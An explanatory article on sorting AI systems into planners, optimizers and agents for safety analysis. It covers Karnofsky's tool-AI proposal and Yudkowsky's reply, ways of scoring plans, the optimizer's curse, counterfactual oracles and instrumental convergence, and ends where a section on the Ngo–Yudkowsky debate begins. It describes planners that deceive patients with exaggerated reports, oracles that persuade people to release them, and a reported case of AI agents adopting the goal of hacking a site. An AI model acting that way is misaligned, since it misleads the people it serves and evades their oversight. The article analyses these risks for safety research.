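# Categorising AI systems for safety analysis as planners, optimizers and agents

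## What are planners, optimizers and agents, and why sort AI systems this way?

AI safety researchers use the categories planner, optimizer and agent to describe how a system comes to do what it does. A planner searches for a course of action and returns it as output without carrying it out. An optimizer finds or brings about things that rank high on some objective. An agent chooses actions because of their expected results. The categories overlap. A chess program that looks for the best move and then plays it is arguably both an optimizer and an agent. If it only suggests the move to a human player, it is also a planner.

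The meaning of "planner" is fairly settled, but researchers dispute the other two terms. They disagree over whether an optimizer has to compare options internally or only has to produce results that rank high. Definitions of "agent" vary more widely. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a paper on guardrails for AI agents, states that the term lacks a standard definition, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven published definitions in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The loosest comes from Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook. They define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. Another of the seven, from Shavit and colleagues, requires actions that keep contributing to goals over an extended period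 when nobody specified the behaviour in advance. This excludes a thermostat, because its behaviour is specified in advance.

People sort systems this way because arguments about danger seldom apply equally to all AI systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions on its own. Even if both used the same code to pick trades, a bad pick by the first would do harm only if a person acted on it, while the second could act without anyone's approval. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that rules treating such different systems identically will either create needless barriers or leave dangerous gaps in oversight. An older reason is that some of the worst failures safety researchers predict, such as a system deceiving its operators or resisting shutdown, would result from goal pursuit itself, if the arguments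 hold, so it matters whether a given system pursues a goal.

### The basic vocabulary

Russell and Norvig explain their designs with an automated taxi, which they described in 1995 as somewhat beyond existing technology. The same example works equally well for explaining the terms that all three categories depend on.

An objective is the standard by which a system, or someone describing it, ranks outcomes or options. A self-driving taxi's objective might rank a safe ten-minute trip above a safe twenty-minute one. An objective that gives each outcome a number is a utility function. A world model is an internal representation that a system uses to predict what would follow from an action or event, for instance that the taxi will take longer to stop in the rain. Search means generating several options, evaluating them against an objective and keeping the best one found, as when the taxi compares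 four routes to the airport. A policy is the rule, learned or written, that maps what a system observes to what it does. A simple example is "if the brake lights ahead come on, brake". An action is any output that changes the system's surroundings, such as a turn of the wheel. A feedback loop exists when those changes alter what the system observes next. For example, the taxi steers left, its cameras show that the kerb is too close, and it steers back.

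An AI system's objective and world model can go wrong separately. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, gives the example of a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even with the goal of delivering pizza, the drone is unsafe if its map mislabels a highway as the destination, because it will set the pizza down in traffic.

The objective also does not have to be inside the machine. The goals in Russell and Norvig's descriptions are the measures by which someone will judge the design. A clock does the right thing by its owner's standard, although nothing inside it ranks one time above another. They are willing to call the clock a degenerate agent because they treat the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Levine accepts that calculators and compilers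 are like the clock, in that any goal belongs to the human operator alone. For AI agents, however, he finds it increasingly useful to speak of the system's own goals. He cites an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after another AI agent, rather than a human, gave them that goal.

### Five systems

Five familiar systems cover most of the range that these terms have to describe.

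| System | What goes in | What it computes | What comes out | Does the result feed back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | A start, a destination, a road map with travel times | Scores for many possible routes | The best-scoring route, on a screen | Only if a driver follows it and asks again |
| Thermostat | A temperature reading and a setting | Whether the reading is below the setting | Heating on or off | Yes, the heating changes the next reading |
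| Chess program | A board position | Scores for lines of moves and replies | One move | Yes in a game, no when it only analyses |
| Chatbot | A message and the conversation so far | Probabilities for the next fragment of text | An answer | Within the conversation; beyond it, only through the reader |
| Coding agent | A task, files, the results of earlier commands | The next command or edit | Commands that a computer runs | Yes, each result joins the next input |

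A route planner is the clearest example of a planner. Its world model is the map, its objective is usually the shortest travel time, and it finishes once it has displayed the route. If the driver misses a turn, that feedback comes from outside the program, which then starts a new search from the new position.

A thermostat generates no options and predicts nothing, but its tight feedback loop keeps a room near twenty degrees through a cold night. Levine thinks agency comes in degrees, and his list of examples starts with the thermostat and goes on to a chess engine, which plans many moves ahead.

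The classic chess program does this by building a tree. From the current position it generates its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own moves after those, and so on as deep as time allows. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches, assumes each side will pick its best move, and works the scores back to the moves available now. Unlike the taxi's, its world model is exact, because it consists of the rules of chess.

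A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network trained to continue text. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, the software around it picks one and appends it, and the model runs again until the answer is complete. The answer affects the world only through whoever reads it, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call a mediated environment. The description in the table doesn't settle whether any of the steps the network carries out between input and output amount to search. Nobody wrote those steps, so finding out requires experiments.

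A coding agent can use the same kind of model in a different arrangement. The model runs inside a scaffold, or harness, which is software that feeds the model's outputs back to it, stores memory and lets it use tools. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes present agents as a fixed language model joined to a general computing device. The run starts with a context that holds only the initial input. At each step the model maps the context to an action, which is either to stop or to request that a particular program be run. When that program finishes, its output is added to the context and the next step begins. If it never finishes, the run is stuck, and nothing guarantees that the agent will ever stop. Given a failing test, a coding agent might run it, read the error, edit a file and run the test again. The second test's output then depends on the agent's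 own edit, and so does the agent's next action.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) divides an agent of this sort into four parts: a goal specification, a generator of policies, a memory, and an interface that fixes which actions and observations are available. This division is conceptual, and the paper does not work out the mathematics. A coding agent plausibly has all four parts. A thermostat has a setting and an interface, but it has no generator of policies because its manufacturer chose its only policy.

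### Two older classifications

Russell and Norvig's textbook series classifies agents by how they get from observation to action. Simple reflex agents apply condition–action rules to their current observation. A taxi that brakes whenever it sees brake lights is an example. This rule is unreliable because tail lights on older cars vary, and a single camera image may not show whether they have just come on. The agent can address this by keeping the previous image and comparing the two. An agent that keeps such an internal record of the world (later editions call it model-based) can also allow for cars it cannot currently see, if it knows something about how traffic moves and what its own manoeuvres do.

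That still does not settle which way to turn at a junction. A goal-based agent adds a description of desirable situations, such as being at the passenger's destination, and predicts what each action would lead to. It looks less efficient than a set of reflexes but is far more flexible. If it starts to rain, the agent revises its estimate of how well the brakes work, and all the affected behaviour changes with it, whereas the designer of a reflex agent would have to rewrite many rules. A utility-based agent gives each state a number instead of only marking whether the goal has been reached. It can therefore choose among the many routes that reach the destination, trade speed against safety, and take into account how likely each outcome is.

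Later editions add learning agents, which improve any of the other designs with experience. The 1995 chapter already shows why learning is needed, with the example of a dung beetle that loses its ball of dung on the way to the nest but still tries to plug the entrance with it, because its evolved behaviour depends on an assumption that no longer holds. Russell and Norvig say that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works on agentic AI, notes that many authors still rely on that account.

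The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the other classification, which has four types, in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about machines far more capable than people. Katja Grace summarises it in *Superintelligence 15*, the notes for a reading group on the book. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts in the world on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. A tool is a system that its makers did not design to show goal-directed behaviour. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, had brought the idea of a tool into the debate in 2012.

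The textbook series sorts systems by internal design, while Bostrom's types depend largely on how people use a system, including what they let it do and how often they step in. An oracle, for instance, may be a tool with no goals or a full agent that its operators allow to act only by answering. The boundaries between types are therefore blurry. Grace says the distinction between genie and sovereign is fine, and that each type could more or less emulate the others. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classifies oracles as a subtype of genies. Grace also tries placing the types on two scales, goal-directedness and human oversight, but finds that they do not quite fit because tools end up in two places.

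The difference shows in real products. Quillette (2024) called ChatGPT an oracle and Custom GPTs, which can be linked to outside actions, genies. The underlying model could be the same in both. A coding agent that stops after each task is also a genie, but it comes closer to a sovereign if its owner leaves it running with a standing instruction to keep a website online. A thermostat, by contrast, has a simple reflex design whether it heats a bedroom or a greenhouse. The chess program is easy to place in the series, among the utility-based agents, but a chatbot is harder to place because its position depends on what its network has learned to do internally.

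### Four tests of a useful category

Since the two classifications cut across each other, an analyst needs a way to judge whether a category is useful for safety analysis. The most important test is whether knowing that a system belongs to the category helps the analyst predict particular failures. Suppose that a designer scores a robot vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it cleans up. If the robot follows a fixed rule, such as sucking wherever the floor is dirty, the analyst should look for situations that the rule does not fit, such as a spilled box of drawing pins. If it searches for whatever scores highest, the analyst should expect it to act like the clever agent in a footnote by Russell and Norvig, which brings in a load of dirt each morning and quickly cleans it up. The category "cleaning robot" is useful to a shop, but it includes both designs and so does not help the analyst predict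 either failure.

An inspector also has to be able to tell whether a system belongs to a category. The square-root key on a calculator could look up its answers in a stored table, or it could compute them by Newton's method, which starts from a guess and improves it until its square is close enough to the number entered. Both methods display the same answer to fifteen decimal places. If a category depends on the method, someone who only presses keys can't tell whether the calculator belongs to it, but someone who reads the program can. For chess, a full table would need about 35<sup>100</sup> entries, so the inspector can at least rule the table out. Proposed criteria for agents and optimizers mix evidence from inside the system with evidence from its behavior. The wiki page *Comparison of terms related to agency* includes questions about whether a system searches through potential answers,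 which requires looking inside it, and whether it helps to predict the system as if it had intentions, which requires only watching it.

A category should still fit a system after the system becomes more capable, because otherwise a safety argument made for this year's version may stop applying without anyone noticing. Bostrom counts the pocket calculator as a narrow oracle with superhuman skill, and nobody looks for goals in a calculator. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 15* that a superintelligent oracle would have to plan how to acquire knowledge, which would require it to be a powerful optimizer. If he is right, an oracle that became superintelligent would still only answer questions, but it would no longer be free of goals.

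A category that fits one system may not fit a larger system built from it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that is not an agent. When a task requires action, the agency would come from explicit scaffold code that people can audit, or from human processes outside the machine. The assembled system may then act in the world even if the predictor is correctly described as a non-agent, so an analyst who has examined only the predictor still has to find out which of its reassuring properties the whole system retains. The paper leaves the design of a tool-using agent on this plan to later work.

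## How does a search-based planner choose a plan, and what is the plan scored on?

A route planner shows a route, and the driver decides what to do with it. Holden Karnofsky argued that engineers could build far more capable AI to work the same way. He was criticising the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a research group that wanted to work out how to give a powerful AI agent goals that would be safe for humanity. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), an extract from his critique, he objects that the institute had assumed advanced AI would be an agent and had hardly considered that it might be a tool.

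Karnofsky's example is Google Maps. A user who dislikes the route it displays can change the settings or ignore the route. Karnofsky admits that someone could fit a utility function to what Google Maps does, because that is possible for any set of actions. But no single quantity determines everything the software does, including what it displays, so he sees no reason for it to trick anyone into taking a route. It might still make an ordinary mistake, such as misinterpreting a question and ranking the wrong answer first.

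Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well, while an agent carries the action out. Programmers can choose which of the two to write wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows, and Karnofsky thought that practically all existing software allowed this. IBM's Watson gave its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its top candidates with their scores instead.

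Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligent oracle would have to plan how to acquire knowledge. Karnofsky found that argument vague, and his definition of a tool avoids the issue by treating the data as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can report which data to collect and why.

### The planner loop

Karnofsky had written the calculation out as code a year earlier, in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. The planner that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed works like this:

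```
objective  = interpret(request)
best_plan  = none
best_score = minus infinity

for each plan in possible_plans:
    outcome = predict(plan, data)
    score   = objective(outcome)
    if score > best_score:
        best_plan  = plan
        best_score = score

show(best_plan)
```

Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest way to reach the airport by nine. The first line turns this request into an objective that ranks on-time trips from cheapest to most expensive and puts late trips below them all. The program then predicts that a taxi would cost £40 and arrive at 8.30, a bus would cost £3 and arrive at 9.20, and a train would cost £12 and arrive at 8.45. The bus would be late and the train is cheaper than the taxi, so the program shows the train. If the last line were `carry_out(best_plan)`, the program would buy the train ticket.

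Karnofsky thought only the `predict` function needed to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He imagined it as human-quality forecasting on better hardware, with more data than any person could process. The `show` function would resemble the Google Maps display, breaking the plan into parts and showing predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

Karnofsky asked Tallinn which function worried him, and Tallinn chose `predict`. Tallinn's other emails suggest two reasons. First, a system can have an implicit goal, as when designers build an oracle to maximise the probability that its answer is true. Second, he thought it would be trivial to add an outer loop that used the predictor to pursue a goal in the world. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably, but not definitely, true.

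### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, calls the proposed system a planning oracle and first objects to the step that goes through every possible plan. Even Google Maps cannot do that, because a city has far too many routes. He would start with A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search method. It builds routes outward from the start, always extending the partial route with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost remaining. If the estimate is never too high, A* returns the lowest-cost route. When A* is too slow, a programmer can use weighted A*, which multiplies the estimated remaining cost by a number greater than one. This usually finds a route sooner, because it favours partial routes that seem close to the destination, but the route may cost up to that many times as much as the best one.

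A* and weighted A* can choose different plans given the same map and objective. Suppose a driver can reach a bridge in 4 minutes, with an estimated 6 minutes left after it, or a ring road in 9 minutes, with an estimated 2 minutes left. A* compares totals of 10 and 11, extends the route over the bridge, finds that the rest does take 6 minutes, and returns a 10-minute trip. Weighted A* with a weight of two doubles the estimates of the time left, so it compares 4 + 12 = 16 with 9 + 4 = 13 and extends the ring-road route. The last stretch takes 3 minutes, and the program returns a 12-minute trip without extending the bridge route.

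Yudkowsky concludes that, even with perfect predictions, the plan any realistic planner chooses depends on which plans its search can easily produce as well as on its objective. For example, anyone can calculate exactly what a sequence of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, but there is no quick way to tell how many turns a scrambled cube is from being solved. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20.

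He also uses the cube to argue against the idea of running human-style prediction on faster hardware. No human brain finds 20-move solutions by its native methods. People found them by studying the structure of the problem and writing programs that solve it differently. So a planner that improved on humanity's best solutions would have to do original computer science and write its own code, which is very different from looking up a route.

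Yudkowsky thinks the proposal doesn't explain how the system understands what the user wants, models the world, finds good plans without trying them all, or explains the result. Explaining the result is harder than it sounds. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the true reason is a tree of billions of positions. If a planning oracle recommends a DNA sequence whose protein cures cancer, people may not even be able to check that the protein folds as predicted.

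Karnofsky responded in the comments with a more exact proposal based on AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. A program would compute the policy that AIXI would follow, print it in readable form, and answer questions about its effects, but the program would contain no code for carrying the policy out. The printing and answering would follow fixed procedures that did not maximise anything. People would inspect the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then put it into practice by other means.

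Yudkowsky answered that a fixed printing procedure would have nothing intelligible to print for AIXI, because its predictions come from a huge collection of programs whose internal states nobody knows how to read. He also doubted that any fixed procedure could describe a plan's effects. Suppose two plans would both get someone's grandmother out of a burning house, but one of them would destroy her music collection. A report listing every physical effect of each plan would never end, and a shorter one would have to select effects according to what people care about. Karnofsky replied that he couldn't read the internal calculations of Google Maps either, yet its display lets him understand the route and the reasons for it. They did not settle whether the same would hold for a much more capable planner.

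Other commenters thought that Yudkowsky had answered the wrong claim. Karnofsky had pointed to a vast range of possible tools, while Yudkowsky had described dangers in those that outperform all of humanity. One commenter argued that Yudkowsky could refute Karnofsky only by showing that useful tools in general, including Google Maps, are covert agents. Another pointed out that automated theorem provers have found results that people had not, without doing anything like human research or rewriting their own code.

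This objection is right about Google Maps, and Yudkowsky's reply doesn't show that theorem provers are really agents. But he was defending a narrower position. He wrote that no particular failure was certain and that a planning oracle might even be the best design. He denied that such a design is obviously safe, or that it would spare its builders the problems that agent designers face. He also denied that it was the natural default, since most software, from memory management to engine control, acts without asking anyone because getting human advice isn't worth the trouble.

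### Three ways to score a plan

The loop leaves one choice open that matters a great deal for safety. The `predict` function has to assume that something happens with the plan, and a commenter on Karnofsky's extract asked what. It could assume that people carry the plan out, or it could assume only that the program outputs it. Yudkowsky considers a further possibility, which is to score the system on how well the user's beliefs match reality. That makes three scoring rules:

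- An *if-followed* score rates a plan by what would happen if someone carried it out.
- An *if-shown* score rates a plan and its report together, by what would happen after the user saw the report.
- An *accuracy* score rates a report by how close the user's beliefs are to the truth after reading it.

Suppose a planner recommends one of two treatments for a disease that nobody recovers from without treatment. Treatment A cures 80% of those who follow it, but it is unpleasant, so only 50% of patients would follow it after reading a plain report. Treatment B cures 50% of those who follow it, and 95% of patients would follow it. The planner could also write an exaggerated report claiming that A cures 99% of patients. Patients would believe it, and 95% would then follow A.

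| Report | Cured if followed | Cured if shown | Error in patients' beliefs about the cure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report on A | 80% | 50% × 80% = 40% | None |
| Plain report on B | 50% | 95% × 50% = 47.5% | None |
| Exaggerated report on A | 80% | 95% × 80% = 76% | 19 percentage points |

A planner with the if-followed score chooses A. It scores every wording of that recommendation equally, exaggerated or not, because the score already assumes that the patient complies. A planner with the if-shown score chooses the exaggerated report by a wide margin. If its designers removed that option, it would recommend B, even though A is the better treatment for anyone willing to take it. This planner lies without having been programmed to, because it compares reports by their results, as the airport planner compares trains and taxis, and a false report has the best results.

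Exaggeration cures more patients in this example, but it also weakens the patient's decision as a check on the planner. Suppose that A damages the kidneys and the designers left kidney damage out of the objective. A patient who reads a plain report may ask about side effects and refuse. The refusal doesn't affect the planner's choice under the if-followed score, but it lowers the number of cures under the if-shown score, so the search favours reports that prevent it.

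The accuracy score rules out the exaggerated report but doesn't favour either treatment, since plain reports on A and B leave patients equally well informed. The planner therefore needs another score to pick the plan. If the accuracy score covers beliefs about what will happen to the patient, a report can also score well by making its own prediction come true. A report that says "you will not recover" could persuade everyone to give up treatment, so that nobody recovers and every reader's belief turns out to be accurate. Yudkowsky borrows a grimmer version from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease and the system's prediction of certain death leads the patient to suicide.

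Karnofsky's description fits the if-followed score, with a separate `show` step that nobody optimises. Whether a real program fits it depends on details that are easy to overlook. Suppose a navigation company trains its predictor on records of which route the app displayed and when the driver arrived. Because some drivers ignored the display, the predictor learns what happens after the app shows a route rather than what happens when someone drives it, so the company has accidentally built an if-shown score. The app has little opportunity to manipulate anyone as long as it can only choose among routes and always displays them in the same format, but the danger grows if it can also choose its words.

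### How search finds errors

Even a planner with the if-followed score and an honest display will tend to predict better results than its chosen plan delivers. Its predictions contain errors, so a plan can score highest either because it is good or because the planner overestimates it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect the result to fall short of that estimate, even if the individual estimates are right on average.

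Smith and Winkler's simplest example, quoted in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so on average the decision-maker expects to gain 0.85 but gains nothing. The effect shrinks when some options really are better than others. A 2007 correction to their paper reports that the average overestimate falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and zero because of a simulation error, so the effect shrinks more slowly than they first thought.

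The problem also gets worse with more search. Chen and Tyler (1999) give a close approximation for the average of the highest of *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution:

Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.5264<sup>1/*n*</sup>)

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into the matching point on the normal curve. Among equally good plans, the formula implies that the planner overrates the best-looking of 10 by about 1.5 standard deviations, the best-looking of 100 by about 2.5, and the best-looking of 1,000 by about 3.2. If 1,000 drugs each cure 50% of patients, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best-looking drug will appear to cure about 66%.

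When all the plans are equally good, choosing the one with the highest estimate does no harm beyond disappointing the user. It can do harm when the planner's estimates are much less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose that 100 well-tested treatments each cure 60% of patients, and the planner's estimates of their cure rates are typically off by about 1 point. Another 100 barely tested treatments each cure 50%, and those estimates are typically off by about 10 points. The highest estimate will be about 62.5% in the well-tested group and about 75% in the other. The planner therefore recommends a barely tested treatment, and ten fewer patients in every hundred recover. A wider search tends to lead a planner towards the plans that its world model describes least accurately.

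Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards the value expected before seeing the evidence, with a stronger pull on less reliable estimates. Suppose that treatments for this disease usually cure about 55% of patients, give or take 5 points. If errors are normally distributed, the planner should keep 25/(25 + 1), or 96%, of the difference between the estimate and 55% for a well-tested treatment, but only 25/(25 + 100), or 20%, for a barely tested one. The 62.5% estimate becomes about 62%, the 75% estimate becomes 59%, and the planner now chooses a well-tested treatment.

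This correction works only if the planner has a rough estimate of how large its errors are, and it may not have one for a wrong assumption in its world model. Real errors also break the assumptions behind the figure of 3.2. If a map wrongly shows a bridge as open, every route over the bridge is wrong in the same way, so comparing more of those routes adds less overestimation than usual. But if very large errors are more common than the normal curve implies, the winning plan's score can be much further off. Karnofsky's readable report offers limited protection because it draws on the same predictions as the search, so it will also show the driver crossing the closed bridge on time.

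### Answers that make themselves true

Oracles that only make predictions have a related problem. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle designed to give the answer most likely to become true. If it has enough freedom in how it phrases the answer, it may choose wording that brings about the predicted event. The paper also notes that users who ask about future risks want a warning that leads people to prevent what it predicts.

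In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. The design is meant to remove the oracle's incentive to manipulate people through its answers. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, would get the highest possible reward by escaping its confinement, and could give at least one answer that would persuade people to release it.

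After the oracle produces an answer, there is a small probability of an "erasure", in which case no person ever sees the answer. Instead, an automatic system stores it, waits to see what happens in the world, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read the answer. The oracle gains nothing by persuading people to release it, because people read its answers only when its reward is already fixed at zero.

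Let *F* be the quantity that the users ask about, *o* the oracle's answer, and *I<sub>E</sub>* a number that is 1 if the erasure *E* happens and 0 otherwise. With squared error as the measure of accuracy, the reward is

*R* = −*I<sub>E</sub>* (*F* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>

The oracle is scored only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, and the answer that minimises expected squared error is the average. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. Since an unread answer can't influence *F*, the oracle cannot improve its score by changing the world to fit its prediction.

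Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was erased before anyone read it, the company earned a fixed profit, which ranged from 25 down to 0 across the companies. If people read the prediction, the company earned 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, a company with a fixed profit of 6 and a predicted profit of 6 earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 when the prediction was read. After training, the network's error went to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones.

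That lasting error is a consequence of the design. Under the same formula, an oracle rewarded on its published answers could predict 10.5 for this company and be right, because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, but publishing the prediction would itself have raised the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, which is the profit the company would have made without a published prediction, even though the actual profit will differ. People need this kind of prediction from a warning. An oracle that predicts severe flood damage if nobody reads its forecast has done its job even if readers strengthen the flood defences and prevent the damage.

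The design has several limits, most of which Armstrong and O'Rourke describe themselves:

- It can answer only questions that an automatic system can check. If someone manages to interfere with that system, the argument for safety fails.
- To learn whether a treatment works, people must commit to testing it when an erasure happens, even though nobody has read the oracle's opinion of it. The same would be true of any plan that people would otherwise try only on the oracle's advice.
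- After an erasure, people must not put the same question to a second oracle. The first could foresee this, and its answer might then take into account the effects of the second oracle's published answer.
- When people read the answer and react to it, the prediction can be badly wrong, as it was for the company profits. Someone who needs to know what will happen after publication has to ask another way.

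The variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* erases answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. Users would not have to throw away real answers, but the system's predictions about what happens when an answer goes unread would presumably depend more on its world model, since no real erasures would test them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. For example, a company choosing which of twenty research projects to fund could give it just those twenty names. People read the oracle's answers, so self-fulfilling ones remain possible. An oracle asked to name the best-performing share might pick one whose price would rise because of its recommendation. For the research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a project picked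 at random, then rewarding the oracle for the difference in results. This rewards a better choice of project, but it is still a form of if-shown score, so the protection comes from the short list, which leaves no room for a persuasive report.

### How engineers build planners now

Planning researchers have long described problems in a formal language called PDDL. A PDDL description lists the available actions, the conditions each one requires, and its effects. A general-purpose planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Writing the description takes expert labour, and language models have offered a way to avoid this work. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, reviews attempts to use them this way and argues that language models should write planners instead of acting as planners.

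The earliest method was to ask a model for a whole plan at once. This worked only on simple problems that resembled the examples in the prompt. Newer models do much better. Katz and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which GPT-5 solved nearly as many standard problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. However, GPT-5 used vastly more computing power, and it did worse when the researchers disguised the problems. Models released since then may have narrowed the gap, but a conventional planner would still need much less computing power on problems it can handle.

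Other researchers put a language model inside a search program and called it at each step to list the possible next states and check whether the goal had been reached. Planning problems can have enormous numbers of states and each call is slow, so these programs had to limit how far and how widely they searched. As a result, they could not guarantee, as conventional search can, that every plan they returned was valid or that they would find a plan if one existed.

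Katz and colleagues prefer to use the language model once, before planning starts. The model can write code that generates next states, tests for the goal and computes the estimate of remaining distance that A* requires. It can translate a plain English description into PDDL for an existing planner. It can also write a policy for a whole family of problems, and the finished program may then do no search. In each case, engineers can test the code and run it many times without calling the model again.

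This partly explains what Yudkowsky called unexplained, at least for narrow problems. The world model and the search become code that a person can read, whereas both would be hard to find inside a language model. Understanding the request is still difficult. Katz and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to send a payment to "all" of a user's friends. This goal is hard to express in classical PDDL because the number of friends is unknown when planning starts.

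The automatic checks can also miss the errors that search tends to find. Most systems that generate PDDL check whether the description is well formed, but Katz and colleagues say these systems rarely deal with deeper faults, such as missing preconditions and unintended side effects. For example, if the description of a payment action omits the requirement that the account contain enough money, a planner looking for the shortest plan will skip adding funds. The plan will be valid according to the description, but the payment will fail.

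## Are powerful plans dangerous whoever carries them out?

Karnofsky expected a tool to be safe because it would show a plan and leave people to carry it out. This protects people from a program that acts without permission, but not from a plan that would do harm whoever carried it out. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) argues that most plans for very hard tasks are harmful in this way. It is a dialogue by the writer Raemon, based on a real conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth.

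In the dialogue, someone asks an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans, ranked by how likely they are to work, and considers what the plans near the top have in common. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. The space of possible plans is enormous, and almost all of them fail. *(Depends on how plans are counted, but holds on almost any count.)*
2. Most of the plans that work involve gaining resources or power, usually through something that pursues goals. *(Depends on how plans are counted.)*
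3. Most ways of gaining resources and power conflict with human values. *(Depends on how plans are counted.)*
4. A search that ranks plans only by whether they work will probably return a typical working plan. *(Depends on how the search samples plans.)*
5. So a search for a plan that cures cancer tends to return a harmful one, even if the system doing the search wants nothing.

Wentworth never states the fourth step outright, but he needs it to get from a claim about most plans to a claim about the plan an oracle would return. He supports the third step by comparing how much information it takes to specify different plans. "Gather resources" takes little, but a plan that respects human values takes much more because those values are complicated.

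### Why so many plans gather resources

The second step relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that the same intermediate steps are useful for a wide range of final goals. Someone who wants to cure cancer and someone who wants to build a moon base can both use money, computers and skilled helpers, and both will fail if somebody stops them halfway. Wentworth adds that pursuing goals is itself useful for many final goals, because an efficient way to get something hard done is to set up a company, a research team or an AI that looks for ways to do it and tries others when those fail. The dialogue calls this "consequentialism", meaning choosing actions for their expected results, not the moral theory of that name.

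Instrumental convergence doesn't make a plan harmful. A laboratory that buys a microscope gains a resource, and the seller is glad to have the money. The argument for danger also needs the claim that most ways of gaining resources conflict with human values. One commenter on the dialogue defends this claim by supposing that stealing money is easier than earning it, in which case a search that ignores the victim's loss would choose theft. But thieves often get caught, so honest trade may well be the more reliable way to pay for a microscope. The claim is more plausible for plans that need far more than other people would willingly give up, or for planners clever enough to evade the police.

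### How to count plans

"Most plans" has no definite meaning until someone decides how to count them. If plans can be any length, there are infinitely many, so each one needs a weight. A common choice is to halve the weight for every extra bit in a plan's description. Suppose that "build a capable AI and have it cure cancer" takes 100 bits to describe and a plan that spells out every laboratory step takes 130, though real plans would be far longer. The short plan then has 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, times the weight of the long one. But if a trillion different 130-bit laboratory plans would work, together they outweigh the short plan by about 900 to one.

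A commenter made a similar point without the numbers. For every plan that builds a powerful goal-pursuer and gives it the problem, there should be a longer plan that lists the actions the goal-pursuer would have taken. The commenter therefore suggested the weaker claim that most *simple* plans that work involve a goal-pursuer.

The count also depends on the form of the answer. Another commenter imagined an oracle that can output only a chemical mixture for injection into a patient. A mixture could in principle contain tiny robots that seize power and then research a cure, but this would need an enormous number of coordinated parts. A far more common bad answer would be a poison that kills both the cancer and the patient. If the oracle instead outputs a program to run on a server, the program has to gain some influence over the world before it can treat anyone, and gaining more is a small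 further step.

The fourth step has a separate weakness because planners don't draw plans at random. A* and weighted A* can return different routes from the same map, and a language model trained on human writing probably starts with the kinds of plan that people write down, such as clinical trials. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that real search methods favour harmful plans, and counting plans doesn't provide one.

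### Ngo and Yudkowsky on solving problems and achieving outcomes

The dialogue was an attempt to explain a point Yudkowsky had struggled to convey a few months earlier. In September 2021, he debated the difficulty of AI alignment over text chat with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was the more optimistic of the two. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute moderated. Yudkowsky asked readers not to summarise him as having one main argument, because what he says depends on which point the other person doubts. The replies below are therefore answers to Ngo's questions, and their prominence here does not indicate how much weight Yudkowsky gives them.

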